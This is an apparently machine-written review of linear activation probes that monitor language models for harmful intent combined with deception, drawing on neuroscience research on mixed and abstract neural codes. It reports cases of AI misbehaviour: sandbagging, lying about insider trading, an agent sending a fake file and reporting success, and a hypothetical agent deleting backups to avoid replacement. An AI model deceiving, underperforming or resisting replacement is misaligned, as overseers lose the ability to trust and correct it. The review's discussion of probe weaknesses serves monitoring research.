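# Linear probes for combined safety conditions: abstraction, separability and transfer

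## What an activation probe does, and what it means to detect two conditions at once

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers a language model computes while processing text and turns them into a score for a condition such as deception or a harmful request. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models. When the score passes a threshold, the system can stop the reply or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check.

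Most probes detect one condition, but some of the situations developers most want to catch combine two, such as harmful intent and deception. A monitor for this combination has to distinguish it from harmless deception, like a bluff in a card game, and from harmful intent without deception, like an open request for malware. Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in the brain, where some codes mix several variables in the same cells (mixed selectivity) and others represent each variable along a consistent axis (abstraction).

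### Activations and linear probes

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a layer-by-layer refinement of each token's representation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

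An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many probe studies, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The points effectively occupy far fewer dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100 for its data.

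A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation *x*:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. Geometrically, *w* is a direction: moving the activation along *w* raises the score, and moving it at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged. All the points with a given score therefore lie on a flat surface, and the surface where the score equals the alarm threshold is the boundary between "condition present" and "condition absent". Because this boundary is flat, a linear probe can isolate only some combinations of conditions.

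To find *w*, researchers collect examples with and without the condition, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle of the model. They then usually compute *w* from these activations using one of two methods.

Logistic regression converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights so that these numbers match the labels as closely as possible. Large weights are usually penalized to keep the probe from fitting noise in the training data. The learned weights define a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

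The difference-of-means method needs no fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: *w* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if each example has a partner that differs only in the condition, the subtraction cancels whatever the partners share.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark, who proposed the difference-of-means probe for this purpose in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), considered a dataset whose statements vary in truth and in an unrelated feature. If the directions for truth and the unrelated feature overlap, logistic regression tends to find a direction tilted away from the unrelated feature, because this separates the training examples more cleanly, and so it misses the direction the model uses to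 represent truth. They found that the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but that the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output. Ying and colleagues compared the accuracy of both methods across different kinds of truth and chose logistic regression.

The choice of examples matters at least as much as the fitting method. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known deception probe (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) is trained. Researchers feed the model a plain factual statement, such as a sentence about the blue whale, as though the model had written it. They do this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement.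 Researchers discard the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. When Natarajan and colleagues varied the training setup, the wording of the two instructions affected performance far more than the layer or the choice of facts.

### From token scores to an alarm

This kind of probe gives one score per token, but a monitor needs one score per reply or conversation. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, which keeps the procedure linear. Other monitors take the highest score, the last score, the highest average over a short sliding window, or a weighted average with learned weights (an "attention" probe).

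Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can miss one dangerous line in a long document, while taking the maximum can trigger on a single stray token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested these options on conversations in which a model's output might have serious consequences, such as medical advice. Averages over all tokens, weighted or not, did best. Using only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that taking maxima worked better for cyberattack requests hidden in very long inputs.

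Pooling also changes the direction that training finds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that two pooling choices, applied to the same layer of the same model, gave harmful-intent directions 73 degrees apart. Any description of a model's harmful-intent direction should therefore include how it was measured.

Probes need far less computation than the usual alternative, a second language model that reads every exchange. That second model can double the cost of running the service if it is as capable as the monitored model. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation needed for monitoring by a factor of about a million. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google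 uses in its Gemini models, got their best results from a two-stage system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model examines the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total.

More elaborate probes still take little compute. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonlinear probe, a small recurrent network that carries information from token to token. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%.

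### Two conditions, four cases

Two conditions that can each be present or absent give four cases.

| | Deception | No deception |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | On behalf of a fraudster, the model messages a pensioner in the name of a bank and says that the savings must move to a "safe account". | A user asks for code to lock a hospital's files, says openly what it is for, and the model writes it. |
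| **No harmful intent** | In a role-played poker game, the model tells the other players that its worthless hand is strong. | A user asks how to fill in a tax form, and the model explains it correctly. |

A conjunction, or logical AND, holds only in the top left cell, so a monitor for "harmful intent and deception" should raise an alarm only there. The monitor is most likely to go wrong in the partial cases, hospital and poker, where exactly one condition holds. For example, a probe that detects only deception will flag the poker game as readily as the fraud.

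XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true in those two partial cells, where exactly one condition holds, and false in the other two. Few people would want an XOR alarm, but XOR is useful as a test because neither condition alone helps predict the answer. Knowing that a message is deceptive doesn't help decide whether exactly one condition holds unless we also know whether the message is harmful. With AND, each condition makes the alarm more likely.

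The deception-only cell also contains cases less innocent than poker. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deception as an expected move in a social game from deception as a breach of trust. In one test, an AI agent was supposed to forward a return label by email but found the file unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported success. Nobody intended harm, but the user would still want to know. Anyone who builds a monitor to detect only both conditions together has chosen to let such cases pass or to leave them to another monitor.

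### Whose harmful intent

In the table, the harmful intent belongs to the user, but it could also belong to the model. For example, an agent might delete a company's backups to prevent its own replacement, then blame a disk failure. Developers tend to treat these as separate problems, calling the first misuse and the second misalignment.

Most of the probe evidence on harmful intent concerns users. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* shows that a linear probe can detect harmful requests in 12 fairly small models, and Kramár and colleagues likewise studied only user input. Alfano and colleagues studied both sides of the conversation and labelled each passage separately, so when a harmful request is followed by a refusal, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal harmless.

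Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that when a person uses a model to write fraudulent text, the deceptive objective belongs to the person, unless the model chooses the misleading words for their effect. The user's intent appears in the request and the model's deception appears in the reply, so a probe that scores one token at a time can detect both together only if the activations in the reply still carry information about the request.

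### Deception is itself a combination

Probe researchers, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, mostly try to detect strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". The definition excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods that the model represents as false but states without aiming to mislead.

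Deception usually has at least three parts: a false or misleading statement, an internal representation of that statement as false, and an aim to mislead. Each can occur without the others. A model that invents a citation by mistake makes a false statement without representing it as false or aiming to mislead. A model that writes a villain's lines in a novel represents the sentences as false but doesn't aim to mislead, because the reader knows they are fiction. A statement can also mislead without being false. Zhang and colleagues count concealment (leaving out a known fact that the report should have included) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem) alongside falsification.

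The aim to mislead is the hardest part to establish. Shkolnikov imagines a program in which one coin toss determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it. This looks like deceit, but the coin toss produced the denial regardless of its effect on anyone. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about animals and models. An opossum playing dead fools predators by reflex, and a model may give false answers as a trained response to a cue. They argue that telling reflex from strategy requires varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

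Many researchers use a weaker criterion for deception. Zhang and colleagues judge only whether a report misleads given what the agent had seen, and make no claim about intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that some probes presented as deception probes are in effect trained as lie detectors. Such a probe may cover only the first two parts of deception. If so, pairing it with a harmful-intent probe would detect "harmful intent and a known falsehood" rather than "harmful intent and deception".

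### The recurring test sets

A few test sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, some adapted from earlier work, recur throughout this research. The counts below come from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026). Yoo and Skapars ran the test sets on a small Llama model, had GPT-4o label each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous ones.

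**Roleplaying** places the model in a simple scenario with an opportunity to lie. It gave 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies.

In **Insider trading**, the model plays a stock trader that receives an illegal tip. In the *report* version, the model has used inside information and must explain the trade to its manager (61 deceptive, 194 honest). In the *confirm* version, it has already hidden the tip, and the manager asks it to confirm that it used no inside information (84 deceptive, 38 honest).

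**Sandbagging** means deliberate underperformance. Researchers instruct the model to do badly on some tasks and to behave normally on others (246 deceptive, 375 honest).

Smith and colleagues doubt that the insider trading scenario shows real strategic deception, since the model may take the elaborate persona as an instruction to play a dishonest character. Another problem for the combined condition is that the labels record deception but do not separately record harmful intent, so high scores on these sets cannot show that a probe distinguishes the top row of the table from the bottom row.

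### Measuring a probe

Suppose a probe gives four deceptive replies the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five honest replies the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The monitor flags any reply that scores above the operating threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four deceptive replies, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five honest replies, a false alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

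AUROC summarises the ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Here the deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor, because a service with mostly innocent traffic needs a very low false alarm rate. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 alarms per million innocent conversations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The probes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* had almost the same average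 AUROC, 0.982, but caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate. The data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that AUROC alone does not determine how much a monitor will catch at the false alarm rate its operator can tolerate.

All of these figures depend on the data used. Transfer is a probe's performance on data of a different kind from its training data. Yoo and Skapars, for example, trained probes on roleplaying and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. Even a change in length can hurt performance, as Kramár and colleagues found when probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Both the ranking and the threshold have to transfer. If every score in a new setting shifts upward by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the false alarm rate at the old threshold rises.

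## What neuroscience found about mixed and abstract codes

Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once can treat the firing rates as a point in a high-dimensional space, as a probe treats an activation, and train a linear classifier on such points. They call this classifier a linear decoder. It interests them partly because a single neuron can do roughly the same computation, since it adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total is high enough. If a linear decoder can detect a combination of conditions from activity in a brain area, a downstream neuron could in principle detect it too.

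For a long time, researchers looked for cells with one clear function. In the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and working memory, they kept finding cells that responded to several things at once with no obvious pattern. Work since 2013 has explained how such cells could be useful and what drawbacks they might have.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

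Take an experiment in which an animal sees a shape that is blue or green and is either a square or a diamond. Let *C* be 0 for blue and 1 for green, and let *S* be 0 for a square and 1 for a diamond. The average firing rate of any neuron across the four cases then fits the formula

rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*CS*

A neuron with pure selectivity has a nonzero *b*₁ or a nonzero *b*₂, but not both, and *b*₃ is zero. In linear mixed selectivity, both *b*₁ and *b*₂ are nonzero and *b*₃ is still zero, so the effects add up. If green adds 5 spikes per second and a diamond adds 3, a green diamond adds 8. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, *b*₃ is not zero, so the green diamond might add 15 spikes per second, or none. At the extreme, a cell fires only for green diamonds.

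*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) uses this formula to test whether the interaction term *b*₃ is needed to explain each neuron's firing rate. The analysis fits the rate first with only the two separate effects, then with *b*₃ added.

Only the third kind of neuron raises the dimensionality of the population. The *b*₁ values of all the neurons together define a direction in the space of firing rates, as do the *b*₂ values and the *b*₃ values. If every *b*₃ is zero, the four cases sit at a starting point, that point plus the colour direction, that point plus the shape direction, and that point plus both. These are the corners of a parallelogram, which is flat however many neurons there are. Pure selectivity also produces a flat figure, with its sides lined up with the axes of individual neurons.

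The list of *b*₃ values is an interaction direction, which carries information about the combination beyond the sum of the separate effects. Unless this direction lies in the plane of the parallelogram, it moves one corner out of that plane, and the four points span three dimensions. The difference in dimensions between linear and nonlinear mixing grows quickly with more variables. Three two-valued variables give eight cases, which occupy three dimensions under linear mixing and up to seven under nonlinear mixing. With ten variables, the cases occupy 10 dimensions under linear mixing and up to 1,023 under nonlinear mixing.

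A linear probe cannot read out XOR when the four cases form a parallelogram. The two cases in which exactly one condition holds sit at opposite corners, and no flat boundary can separate them from the other two. A flat boundary can separate them if the four points do not lie in one plane. The next section works through the four-point case with numbers.

### High dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

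A memory experiment analysed in 2013 showed that the prefrontal cortex has these extra dimensions and that they tend to shrink when the animal makes a mistake. Two monkeys saw two objects one after the other, with a delay after each. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw a test sequence and released a bar if it matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The four first objects, three second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. The recordings covered 237 neurons.

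The researchers first checked whether the population carried information that no single cell showed. A cell is usually called selective for the task if its average rate differs between recognition and recall. The researchers removed this difference from every cell by adding noise that equalised the two averages but preserved the differences between individual conditions. If all the cells had been purely selective, no information about the task would have remained. A decoder could still recover the task, although its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember. A cell that fires more for one object during recognition and more for another during recall has no overall preference for either task, but a decoder that combines many such cells can recover the task from them.

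Dimensionality is hard to measure directly because noise scatters the points in every direction and makes any code look high-dimensional. There are 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million, to sort 24 conditions into two labelled groups. The researchers instead estimated how many of these divisions a linear decoder could carry out on trials it had not seen, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. With enough neurons, the recorded responses reached the maximum of 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise stayed below 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 workable divisions.

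"Enough neurons" meant more than the 237 recorded, so the researchers made extra ones by relabelling the objects in real responses. For example, they treated a cell's response to object A as a new cell's response to object B. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, but the estimate for large populations still relies on the assumption that unrecorded cells behave like the recorded ones.

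In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and fell sharply on error trials. A decoder read both object identities as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten the objects. The gap in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each cell's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Errors were therefore correlated with weaker nonlinear mixing in particular, though this does not show that the weakening caused them. The researchers suggested that a source of variability unrelated to the task might have disturbed the mixing.

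Nonlinear mixing also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes a navigation task in which the reward location depended on the XOR of a remembered cue and a visible one. Many neurons in the back of the cortex responded to a single combination of memory and cue, and a fairly small number of them was enough to represent the reward direction accurately. Disrupting activity in the visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas impaired the decision, which shows that the animals needed these areas but not that they needed the mixed cells in them.

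### Is mixing reliable or fragile?

Mixing variables allows many different divisions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) gives another reason to mix them: mixed codes let unreliable neurons transmit information reliably.

Suppose each stimulus has three features. In a pure code, one cell is active for each feature, so a stimulus activates three cells. In a fully mixed code, each combination of the three features has its own cell, so a stimulus activates only one. In both codes, changing one feature switches one cell off and another on, so the responses to the two stimuli are equally far apart, but the mixed code needs a third of the activity. If the brain uses the activity it saves to make the responses stronger, they move further apart and noise is less likely to turn one into another.

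The disadvantage of a mixed code is that it needs more cells. With ten possible values per feature, the pure code needs 30 cells and the fully mixed code needs 1,000. Random wiring would need many more than 1,000 to cover the combinations, although *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* points to models that produce mixed cells more efficiently through learning rules that strengthen connections between cells that fire together.

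*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) describes a model network of randomly connected units, to which the researchers added increasing amounts of noise. The more variables a unit combined, the faster its selectivity disappeared, and the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity. This result is compatible with the reliability argument, which concerns noise in the responses of the mixed neurons themselves. That noise matters less when the responses are far apart. In the network model, the noise entered with the input, before the mixing, and a cell that responds only to one exact combination can fail if any part of that combination arrives corrupted. The 2013 analysis of prefrontal cortex included a similar theoretical argument, which would fit the error trials, where the separate objects remained readable after the nonlinear component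 had weakened.

### Sparse firing and the balance with generalization

A readout should respond differently to different situations but the same way to slightly different versions of one situation. Neuroscientists call the first ability discrimination and the second generalization. In networks with random connections, the balance between them depends on how sparse the firing is.

In the standard model, each neuron in a layer receives a random selection of inputs from several sources, such as context and stimulus. It fires if its total input passes a threshold, and this threshold makes the mixing nonlinear. If the threshold is low, each neuron fires for many input patterns. Similar patterns then activate largely the same neurons, which helps generalization. A high threshold makes firing sparse, so similar patterns activate more distinct sets of neurons. This helps discrimination, but a little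 noise can also change which neurons fire.

The fly's smell system is a biological version of this layer. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) reviews work on its roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which responds to few odours. If only one cell responded to each odour, the fly could tell apart no more than 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to fire. Some overlap between responses also helps the fly recognise the same fruit from slightly different mixtures of chemicals. In computational studies of such layers, responses vary more from trial to trial when fewer than about 10% of the cells respond.

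In 2013, Barak and colleagues analysed randomly connected neurons and found the best balance in roughly the same range. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* (2019) reports that its model initially performed best with 10 to 15% of cells active, and notes that this is similar to the 2013 result. After the model replaced some of its neurons with new ones over many simulated days, as the hippocampus does, the optimum fell to 4 to 5%.

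The optimum also depends on what the readout has to learn. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) shows that sparse firing suits functions that change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, while dense firing suits functions that change gradually. Earlier studies had sorted inputs into random categories, so neighbouring inputs often needed opposite answers. This favoured sparse firing and hid the dependence on the task. The figure of about 10% therefore applies to one family of tasks and wiring schemes, and need not hold for a population whose wiring reflects what it has learned.

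### Three ways to measure a code

In the random models, generalization means handling noisy versions of a familiar condition. A harder form is decoding a variable in a condition left out of the decoder's training. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) based their definition of abstraction on this harder form in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, and tested for it in two monkeys that had learned a task with a hidden rule.

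The monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal images. For two images the correct response was to release the button, and for the other two it was to keep holding. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the four images. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. The experimenters called each set of rules a context. In the trials they analysed, nothing on the screen identified the context, so the monkey had to work it out from recent events.

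The monkeys' first response after a switch was usually wrong, but after seeing one or more images under the new rules, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules. Their accuracy soon reached about 90%.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the variables that define the task: context, value (whether a reward follows) and action. The other 32 are mostly arbitrary. Bernardi and colleagues computed three measures from these divisions.

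**Shattering dimensionality** is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 divisions. For each division, the decoder is trained on some trials from all eight conditions and tested on other trials from the same conditions. A high value means a readout can make many different divisions. The average includes only balanced divisions, so it excludes splits of one condition against all the rest, which is the form AND takes.

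**Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP)** uses the same kind of decoder but leaves whole conditions out of training. To measure it for context, the researchers trained a decoder on three of the four conditions in each context and tested it on the remaining two. CCGP is the average accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the two test conditions. They counted a variable as abstract if its CCGP was clearly higher than in simulated data with the eight conditions at random positions.

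**The parallelism score** requires no decoder. It pairs each condition on one side of a division with a condition on the other and draws an arrow between the mean firing rates of each pair:

*v*ᵢ = (*f*(*a*ᵢ) − *f*(*b*ᵢ)) / |*f*(*a*ᵢ) − *f*(*b*ᵢ)|

Here *f*(*a*ᵢ) and *f*(*b*ᵢ) are the mean firing rates in the two conditions of pair *i*, and dividing by the length makes every arrow one unit long. The four pairs give four arrows, and the score is the average cosine of the angle between two arrows, taken over all six pairs of arrows. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. There is no obvious right way to pair the conditions, so the researchers tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest score.

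A high parallelism score usually, but not always, goes with high CCGP. If two arrows are parallel but one is much shorter, the conditions at the short arrow's ends lie close together, and a decoder trained on the long arrow may put both on the same side of its boundary. Noise that is larger in some directions than in others can also tilt the boundary so that it is no longer perpendicular to the arrows.

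Four conditions, two contexts by two values, are enough to show how the measures differ. Bernardi and colleagues compared these arrangements:

| Arrangement of the four conditions | CCGP | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | At chance | Maximal |
| Two tight clusters, one for each context | Maximal for context | Low, since only context is readable |
| A square | High for context and value | High, but XOR is unreadable |
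| A distorted square | High for context and value | Maximal |

The first arrangement shows why ordinary decoding accuracy is a poor test of abstraction. A decoder can separate the contexts by learning where each condition is, even when the conditions within a context have nothing in common. It then has no basis for classifying a condition it was not trained on.

### Abstraction and separability in the same neurons

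Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory), 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they treated as another part of the prefrontal cortex. They analysed two 900-millisecond periods. The first ended just before any response to the new image could reach these areas, so value and action in that period refer to the previous trial. The second covered the response to the new image.

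| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering dimensionality before the image response | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Abstract variables before the image response | Context, value | Context, value, action | Context, value, action |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Abstract variables after the image | Context, value, action | Value, action | Value, action; context at most weakly |

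In every area and period, a decoder could read nearly all of the 35 divisions, yet at least two of the task's variables were abstract. In *Neural population geometry*, a review of such methods, Chung and Abbott (2021) emphasize that the brain achieved abstraction without discarding information about other variables.

Decoding accuracy and CCGP also diverged in individual cases. Just before the image appeared, context was abstract in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Afterward, a decoder could read context there with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the monkey has to mix context with the image's identity to choose an action, and that this nonlinear mixing temporarily breaks up the abstract format. The decision happened too quickly for them to test this idea with the neurons they had.

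On trials where the monkey made a mistake, CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral area and 0.065 in the cingulate area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but the uncertainty around those figures was about three times as large, and the changes were not significant. Bernardi and colleagues took this difference as evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour, not just the presence of the information. The data support a link between abstraction and correct performance, but they do not clearly establish that ordinary decodability lacks one, because decoding accuracy fell nearly as much as CCGP in the two prefrontal areas.

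The main result has two further limits. First, the monkeys knew the held-out conditions well, even though the decoder had not been trained on them, so CCGP shows that a readout could generalize but not that the monkeys would generalize to a situation they had never met. Second, the researchers recorded only a few neurons at a time and combined neurons from separate sessions into populations. Combining sessions removes most of the noise correlations between neurons, which can make a division easier or harder to read.

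Similar geometry appeared in artificial networks. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, a linear decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two splits the network was trained to report had a CCGP above chance, so training for two outputs was enough to make those two variables abstract.

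### How a distorted cube allows both

If each of the task's three variables had a fixed direction and nothing else affected the firing rates, the eight conditions would sit at the corners of a box, treated here as a cube for simplicity. Machine learning researchers call such a code disentangled or factorized. The four edges that represent a change of context are parallel, so a decoder for context trained on some of the conditions works on the rest.

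A flat boundary can separate only 7 of the 35 balanced divisions of a cube's corners without error. Three of these split the cube into opposite faces, one for each variable. The other four put a corner and its three neighbours on one side, which separates cases where at least two of three conditions hold from the rest. The 28 divisions that no flat boundary can separate without error include the XOR of any two variables.

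Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the brain's code could be such a box. They simulated boxes whose side lengths reproduced the measured CCGP for context, value and action, added noise, and computed the shattering dimensionality 100 times for each brain area. The recorded code's shattering dimensionality was higher than in every simulation, by more than ten times the spread between simulations. The code is therefore close enough to a box for its main variables to generalize, but it has dimensions that a box lacks.

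One face of the cube is enough to show how little distortion this takes. Start with a square of side *s*. Raise two opposite corners by a height *h* above the plane and lower the other two by the same amount. A flat boundary at the original height now separates the raised pair from the lowered pair, so XOR has become readable. The two edges that represent a change of context are no longer quite parallel, since one slopes up and the other slopes down. The cosine of the angle between them is

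(*s*² − 4*h*²) / (*s*² + 4*h*²)

If *h* is a tenth of *s*, the cosine is 0.92. A decoder trained on one edge tilts a little, but it still puts the ends of the other edge on the correct sides. Without noise, this remains true until *h* reaches half of *s*. When *h* is between zero and that limit, context and value generalize perfectly and all three balanced divisions of the four points are separable. The same reasoning applies to the whole cube, where interactions between the variables can add as many as four dimensions to the original three.

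Noise raises the lower end of this range. If *h* is small compared with the random variation in that direction, the raised and lowered pairs overlap and XOR becomes hard to read. A large population can compensate, because when many neurons each contribute a small interaction effect, the separation grows with the number of neurons while independent noise along that direction does not. For the same reason, the nonlinear component is easy to overlook in single cells, where the linear part usually dominates. Bernardi and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a wide range of distortions gives high scores on both measures.

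Separability and abstraction therefore trade off at the extremes, but not strictly between them. In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) arrange the possible codes along a range, from random codes, which permit the most divisions and generalize least, to one-dimensional codes, which keep only what the current task requires. Disentangled codes lie in between, and mildly distorting them recovers much of the separability of random codes.

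### How learning moves the code

The monkeys in both of these experiments had learned their tasks before the recordings began. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed learning from the first session. Two macaques saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue squares and green diamonds but not the other two combinations, so it depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, but they looked away more often when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning.

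The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so each session sampled new neurons, 376 in all. Neurons from the early sessions mixed the variables in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from random, and a decoder could read colour, shape and their XOR. Over the following weeks, XOR stayed as readable, but decoding got worse for colour, shape and the shape's width, which never affected the reward. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the neurons' selectivity moved towards a model in which cells respond mainly to the XOR.

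The XOR also became more abstract. A decoder trained to recognise it on trials of one colour worked increasingly well on trials of the other. A nonlinear combination can thus acquire a consistent direction of its own if the animal has learned that it matters. But the XOR also predicted the reward, so the neurons might have been responding to the expectation of juice.

A second experiment removed this ambiguity. Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules as blue and green. Each colour determined which shape would be rewarded, but the monkey could not predict the reward until the shape appeared. At first, the neurons that distinguished blue from green were not the ones that distinguished pink from khaki (a correlation of −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained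 on one pair of colours worked on the other. The accuracy of ordinary decoding within each pair did not change, so learning had aligned information that was already there.

These results seem to conflict with the 2013 experiment, in which high dimensionality accompanied correct answers. Wójcik and colleagues think the difference may come from training. Their monkeys faced one unchanging rule from the start, and one feature of the stimuli was never useful. Monkeys in the earlier experiments learned their tasks in parts or switched between blocks with different rules, so a feature that was irrelevant in one block could matter in the next. An animal that has to switch between conflicting tasks has reason to keep many combinations readable, including ones that an animal with a single rule could lose without harm.

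## Which combinations a linear probe can read: a worked example

A monitor for harmful intent combined with deception has to read only one combination, whereas the animals in the previous section had reason to keep many readable. The monitor's combination is a logical AND, which is among the easiest to read. A linear probe can read it from a flat code with no interaction direction if the training data include the right cases.

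### Labelling the corners of a square

The four cases from the first section form the corners of a square, with harmful intent increasing to the right and deception increasing upward. The fraud is at the top right, the hospital malware at the bottom right, the poker bluff at the top left and the tax form at the bottom left. Any condition built from the two variables is a choice of which corners count as positive, so there are 16 possible conditions.

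A straight line can separate 14 of them. Two are trivial because they make every corner or no corner positive. Four make one side of the square positive, four make a single corner positive, and four make every corner but one positive. AND makes a single corner positive, so a line can separate the fraud case from the other three.

The two that fail are the diagonals, XOR and its complement. In a flat code, harmful intent adds a fixed amount to a linear score and deception adds another fixed amount. The fraud case gets both amounts, the tax case gets neither, and the hospital and poker cases get one each. Therefore

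score(fraud) + score(tax) = score(hospital) + score(poker)

An XOR alarm would need both scores on the right to be above the threshold and both scores on the left to be below it. The right-hand sum would then be larger than the left-hand sum, but the two sums are equal for any choice of weights, so no linear probe on these scores can act as an XOR alarm.

With three variables, the cases sit at the corners of a cube, and a plane can separate 104 of the 256 possible labellings. With four variables, the figure is 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. A linear probe therefore cannot read most arbitrary conditions from such a code, but it can read an AND of any number of conditions. Suppose each condition scores +1 if present and −1 if absent. The scores add up to *k* if all *k* conditions hold and to at most *k* − 2 if any is missing, so a threshold of *k* − 1 separates the two cases.

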